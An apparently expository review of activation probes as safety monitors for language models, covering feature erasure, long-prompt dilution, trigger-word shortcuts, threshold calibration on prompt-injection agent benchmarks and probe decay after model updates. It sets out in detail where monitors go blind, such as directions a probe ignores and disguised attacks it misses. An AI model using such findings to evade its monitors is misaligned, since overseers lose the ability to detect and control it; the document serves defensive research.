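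The logic puzzles are still only a partial test of whether training erases an unused feature. Training rewarded a valid proof more than an unsupported claim, so working out which goals followed helped the model earn more reward. Checking whether information is missing has no such benefit when all the training problems are solvable.

Shi and colleagues train the same starting models with and without unanswerable problems, so their setup would suit a stronger test. Researchers could fit a probe for missing information on the starting model, then apply it unchanged to both trained versions and also refit it on each. Refitting is necessary because training can rotate a feature's direction without removing the feature, as Bottman and Oblomkov note from other work on reward training. If the unchanged probe failed but the refitted one worked, the model would still represent the information, only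 in a different direction. If refitted linear and nonlinear probes failed at every layer of the version trained only on solvable problems, but worked on the version also trained on unanswerable ones, that would be good evidence of erasure.

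## Probes and monitors that read the model's own representation

A monitor watches a deployed model and flags problems. One way to build a monitor that takes little extra compute is to apply a probe to the model's activations, the internal numbers it already computes while processing a request. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google developed such probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and reports that Google now runs them on user-facing versions of Gemini. These monitors get information about the input only from the model's activations, so they can't detect anything the model's representation leaves out.

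### What a monitor inherits from the model

If a model gives two inputs the same representation $z$, a monitor that reads only $z$ gives them the same score $g(z)$, whatever function $g$ it uses. More labelled examples, a larger probe or a better threshold can't separate them.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) applies the same reasoning to agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks. If a model computes its activations deterministically from a text, the activations contain no information about the agent's future behaviour that isn't in the text. A probe can still beat a text classifier in practice, because the model may have turned hard-to-extract information into a form that a linear classifier can use.

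Two inputs rarely have exactly the same representation, and in language models two prompts almost never do. But a linear probe also has trouble separating inputs whose representations are very close. If two representations are at most $\varepsilon$ apart, the scores of a linear probe with weights $w$ differ by at most $\lVert w\rVert\varepsilon$. For example, if $\lVert w\rVert = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the scores differ by at most 0.02. Larger weights would widen the gap between the scores, but they would also amplify any noise in the same direction.

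The argument applies only to the part of the representation that the monitor reads. A probe that reads one layer at the last token can't use a feature that is missing there, even if other tokens or earlier layers still contain it.

### One direction out of thousands

A linear probe uses even less of the representation. It computes $s = w\cdot z + b$ and converts this score into a probability with the logistic function. Moving $z$ in any direction perpendicular to $w$ leaves the score unchanged. In Llama-3.1-8B, whose representation has 4,096 numbers, a single probe's score is therefore unaffected by movement in 4,095 independent directions. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, define the *probe-invisible subspace* of a set of probes as all the directions that change none of their scores. For ten probes on the same model, this subspace still has at least 4,086 dimensions.

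Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, $(z_1, z_2)$. Harmless requests form a cluster around $(-2, 0)$ and harmful ones a cluster around $(2, 0)$, each with a standard deviation of 1 in both directions. If harmless and harmful requests are equally common, the best possible probe is $s = 4z_1$. The table compares the probe's output with the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cluster.

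| Input | Representation | Probability of harm | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical harmless request | (−2, 0) | 0.0003 | 0 |
| Typical harmful request | (2, 0) | 0.9997 | 0 |
| Halfway between the clusters | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 4 |
| Distant input | (−2, 12) | 0.0003 | 144 |

About 99% of ordinary requests have a squared distance below 9.2, so the distance easily identifies the last input as unusual. The probe gives that input the same score as a typical harmless request. The probe's score is uncertain only for the input between the clusters, which is much closer to the training data. An input at $(-6, 0)$ would get an even more confident score, because the probe's confidence grows with distance from the boundary, even where it had no training examples.

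The distant input has an unread feature that a better detector can use. If the model had mapped the input to $(-2, 0)$, neither score would help detect it.

### Long prompts in Gemini

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on prompts under 10,000 tokens and tested them on prompts of nearly a million tokens, in which an attack request came before, after or between large amounts of ordinary code. The probes all read the same layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash but differ in how they combine the tokens into one score.

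| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long-prompt attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted mean | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Same, replaced by a maximum after training | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention-weighted, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

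Averaging explains the first failure. If an attack has 500 tokens that each score 10, its mean score is 10. Adding 900,000 tokens of code that each score −1 lowers the mean to −0.99. Taking the maximum avoids this dilution but gives a long harmless prompt many more chances to set off an alarm. If each token had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, 900,000 tokens would cause a false alarm 59% of the time. The best of the short-trained designs in the table averages scores over windows of ten tokens and then takes the highest average, so a single odd token matters less.

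The probe is at fault here. Another detector using the same activations missed 3% of the attacks, so the model had represented them well enough. Training on long prompts also worked, but it took 22 times the resources of training on short prompts.

Disguised attacks are harder to diagnose. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote short attacks as part of a story, the windowed probe missed 42% of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the same requests, missed 21%. The maximum-based probe missed only 4%, but its false alarms would make it unusable. The activations therefore contained at least some evidence of the disguised attacks, but no probe could use it with an acceptable rate of false alarms.

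### Trigger words and training data

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained classifiers to separate malicious from harmless prompts using a model's last-layer representation of the last token. The classifiers were above 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets. They caught between 0% and 30.5% of the malicious requests in HarmBench, which was absent from training, depending on the model and the training set.

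Simple classifiers that only counted words and short phrases were nearly as accurate as the probes on familiar data, mostly above 95%. To see what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content of each malicious prompt but kept its grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When the team reworded these prompts to remove the typical phrasing, the probes flagged at most 17%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program).

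The HarmBench result may partly reflect a bad threshold. Each new test set contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, and Wang and colleagues report accuracy rather than AUROC, so malicious prompts might still have scored higher than harmless ones. But a bad threshold can't explain why rephrasing a harmless prompt changed the probe's classification. The probe learned to rely on phrasing because phrasing was enough to predict the label in its training data, so the feature suppression happened in the probe rather than in the model.

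A fairer test of the model trains probes on harmless and unsafe prompts that share alarming words. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest, which pairs harmless questions with unsafe ones in similar language. On held-out types of question, the probes had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. The activations therefore gave the probes more information than the presence of alarming words. On OR-Bench, a separate benchmark of toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound dangerous, the probes' AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier.

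Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured how well a probe trained on one kind of example works on others. The probes read the activations of Gemma-3-27B-IT, an open model from Google, and were trained on conversations written by other language models. Each probe was trained to detect one of three concepts, which were a high-stakes situation, a reply that could injure someone, and a reply that did what the user asked. Each concept covered four to six kinds of conversation. The kinds for the third concept included unjustified refusals and answers that contradicted a supplied document.

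Whichever concept the probe was learning, about 7 to 11 examples of a given kind of conversation typically produced half of the possible improvement on that kind. Examples of other kinds were better substitutes for some concepts than for others. A probe trained on one kind and tested on the others had an AUROC of 0.98 for high-stakes situations, 0.86 for harmful replies and 0.80 for following instructions. With real conversations instead of generated ones, the figures were 0.87, 0.75 and 0.59.

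Probes trained on the test distributions themselves reached an AUROC of about 0.98 for all three concepts, so the model's representation was not the obstacle. Developers can narrow a known gap with about a dozen well-chosen examples, but closing it takes more. But they can't write examples of a failure nobody has anticipated. For a concept like instruction-following, 590 conversations written without a description of the test cases raised the average AUROC only to 0.71.

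### Missed alarms behind a high AUROC

A monitor needs a threshold, but AUROC does not depend on one. Gao tested a probe on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which the agent's tools return text containing hidden malicious instructions. The agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B, attempted each case ten times. After the agent read the injected text, the probe predicted, before the agent's next action, whether it would carry out the instructions.

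A probe on the average activation had an AUROC of 0.922 across individual attempts. Gao used separate cases to choose a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases. At that threshold, the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent had obeyed at least once. At a threshold meant for 10%, it caught four. It raised no false alarms at either threshold, so both were stricter than those limits required.

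A second probe, on the last token, had the opposite problem. At the threshold chosen to allow 10% false alarms, it caught 20 of the 38 cases but raised false alarms on 14 of 75 (18.7%). A monitor that used text and other visible information, but no activations, also exceeded the limit, with 20% false alarms. The cases used to choose the thresholds evidently differed from the test cases, which affected monitors with and without access to activations. The choice of threshold therefore explains most of the problem at 10%. At 5%, the last-token probe caught only two cases, and the scores may overlap too much for any threshold that strict to work well.

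Repeated checks make a threshold harder to choose. If a probe has a 5% chance of a false alarm on each harmless attempt, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten attempts is $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$. Developers therefore need to base the threshold on the highest score in each case. Even if they set it at the highest score among $m$ independent harmless cases, the true false-alarm rate could exceed 5% with probability $0.95^m$. Reducing that probability below 5% takes 59 cases. On a second benchmark, where the agent operated a business website, the AUROC was 0.874, but Gao had only 23 harmless cases for calibration, so the procedure did not set a threshold.

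Activations can still be useful despite these results. On a benchmark of high-stakes requests, adding them to a text-only monitor raised the share it caught from 38% to 64% at the 5% threshold.

### When the model changes

Developers update models far more often than they collect new labels, so they want to keep using old probes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged after various updates to the models. After quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 2% of tests. It fell that much in 43% of tests after fine-tuning with LoRA, and in 54% after LoRA combined with quantization.

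The damage depended heavily on what the probe was meant to detect. Across all updates, drops of that size occurred in 57% of tests for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for a probe that separated unsafe requests from harmless ones that sound unsafe. Small drops in AUROC could also accompany larger drops in detection at strict thresholds. The high-stakes probes lost a median of only 0.014 in AUROC, but the share of cases they detected at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by a median of 12 percentage points.

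Tsatsos found that probes from four base models lost almost no performance when applied to the models' successors. Each base model had two successors, a chat model from the same developer and a reasoning model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. In the successors, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the base-model probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

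Simple geometry explains part of this. If two classes form equal round clouds whose centres are $d$ standard deviations apart along the probe's direction, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt 2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A rotation by an angle $\theta$ reduces $d$ to $d\cos\theta$. At 30 degrees, 87% of the separation remains, and an AUROC of 0.93 falls only to 0.90. The probes on the reasoning models did better than this, keeping 88% to 98% of the separation when their angles predicted 82% to 86%. Some of the rotation was probably into directions that the probes ignore.

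The two studies also agree where they overlap. Both trained probes on XSTest, and Duan's most stable probe was one of these. Duan's other probes were trained to detect different things, and all of them used only the final token at six fixed layers. Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens and chose layers where the two classes separated well, which may have made those probes more stable.

A stable AUROC does not guarantee that an old threshold still works. If an update moves every representation by the same amount, every score shifts equally, which changes how many inputs the probe flags but not how it ranks them. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models.

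### Drift and collapse

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found much faster decay in small language models that were still in training. Within 1,500 further steps, old probes performed close to chance, but the information remained. Dingeto ran about 7,000 unlabelled inputs through both versions of a model and fitted an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a shift) from one set of representations to the other. This restored the probes in all nine cases, which included pairs of models trained from different random starts. A pure rotation recovered only about half of the lost performance. Duan's unlabelled realignment likewise repaired all 111 cases that needed it.

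Dingeto also produced a collapse that no realignment could fix, by adding a training loss that pulled each representation towards a reconstruction of itself with some details left out. The model predicted text as well as before, but even newly trained probes could no longer recover those details.

The difference depends on whether the change is reversible. Suppose an update turns every representation $z$ into $z' = Mz + c$. If $M$ has an inverse, replacing the probe's weights $w$ with $w' = (M^{-1})^\top w$ and adjusting its constant to match restores exactly the old scores. If $M$ sends some direction $u$ to zero, inputs that differ only along $u$ now have the same representation, and the inheritance argument applies. For example, if a representation consists of two numbers, rotating it by 90 degrees breaks a probe that reads the first number, but a map can rotate it back. If the update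 instead sets the first number to zero for every input, no map can recover it.

Lee and Kondor give a reason to expect reversible changes between the representations of models that behave alike. They prove that if two models produce identical logits, an invertible affine map connects their final-layer representations, provided that the representations vary in every direction and the heads use every direction. The shared logits then determine each model's representation. The exact theorem doesn't cover earlier layers or updates that change behaviour, as most fine-tuning does.

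Dingeto attributes the collapse to lost information, but all these probes were linear. The usual test for erasure would also require newly trained nonlinear probes and probes trained on rescaled features to fail.

In an experiment closer to ordinary narrow training, Dingeto trained Pythia-160M, a small public language model, with an extra loss that rewarded it for keeping the recent presence of certain words readable at one layer. New probes could then detect these words with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. When training continued without the extra loss, the AUROC fell to between 0.83 and 0.85 after 250 steps and to about 0.80 after 2,000, close to that of a model trained without the extra loss from the start. Dingeto fitted new probes each time, so drift can't explain the decline. Applying the extra loss at every tenth step kept the AUROC between 0.85 and 0.90. A feature can therefore become much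 harder to read within a few hundred steps after training stops rewarding it, although these tests, like the earlier ones, don't distinguish weakening from erasure.

### Adding a novelty check

A monitor can flag inputs that a probe misses by measuring how unusual they are, separately from how harmful they look. A Mahalanobis distance on the same activations catches the distant point in the two-cluster example and takes very little compute. It still can't detect differences that the model no longer represents, and variation in irrelevant directions can hide the differences that remain.

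A novelty check would also fill a gap in a common way of combining monitors. Kramár and colleagues send a request to a larger classifier, a prompted language model, only when the probe's score falls in an uncertain middle range. The combination made fewer errors than either part alone while forwarding about 8% of requests. But an unfamiliar input with a confident score never reaches the second classifier. Forwarding unusual inputs as well would let the second classifier check them, without treating every unusual request as an attack.

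*A second frozen encoder* does not inherit any loss of features in the monitored model, as in domain filtering for images. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) uses three public text encoders, none of them part of the model being protected. The method learns typical use from about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones, based on each prompt's position relative to its neighbours, and flags prompts that don't fit.

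The method's FPR@95 is the share of safe prompts it flags when its threshold catches 95% of harmful ones. For the better of its two versions, this was 2.0% on a collection of offensive posts, 15.8% on the malicious requests in AdvBench, 58.5% on HarmBench and 81.4% on XSTest. The method works when harmful text looks unlike ordinary requests, but unsafe XSTest questions are short and plainly worded, so they look typical.

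Even the good results need some caution, because the safe test prompts came from the same collections of instructions as the training data, while the harmful ones came from other datasets. A detector could therefore succeed by recognising a social media post, harmful or not. Image benchmarks that pair different datasets have the same weakness. Two of the four neighbour measurements also compare a prompt with the other test prompts, so a lone attack might score differently from one that arrives among many similar attacks.

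*Reading several layers* keeps the monitor inside the model but lets it use features that later layers have lost. The best evidence comes from image classifiers, where a Mahalanobis detector missed far fewer images of house numbers when it combined all layers. The benefit is less certain for language-model monitors. Reading several layers may help with features that fade towards the output, but it won't protect a monitor from model updates, since Duan found that fine-tuning damaged probes at most of the depths tested.

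*Refitting after every update* deals with drift. Realignment needs access to both versions of the model but no labels. Developers can also recompute a novelty check's means and covariances from unlabelled ordinary inputs, though they still need labelled cases to check the threshold. If the inputs used to fit the realignment map never vary along some direction, developers can't use them to learn how the update changed that direction. The map could then restore the probe on familiar requests but still misplace unfamiliar ones, so the inputs used for fitting should be much broader than normal traffic.

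Some newer tools translate activations into text instead of reducing them to a score. An explanation is usually judged by how well a second network can reconstruct the activations from it. As Dingeto points out, this doesn't penalise a false claim that leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Dingeto audited a public tool of this type, built for Qwen2.5-7B. The second network reconstructed the activations well, but changing a specific claim to a false one noticeably affected the reconstruction for only about 2% of claims. That figure is a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive, but a good reconstruction score is still weak evidence that a particular claim is true.
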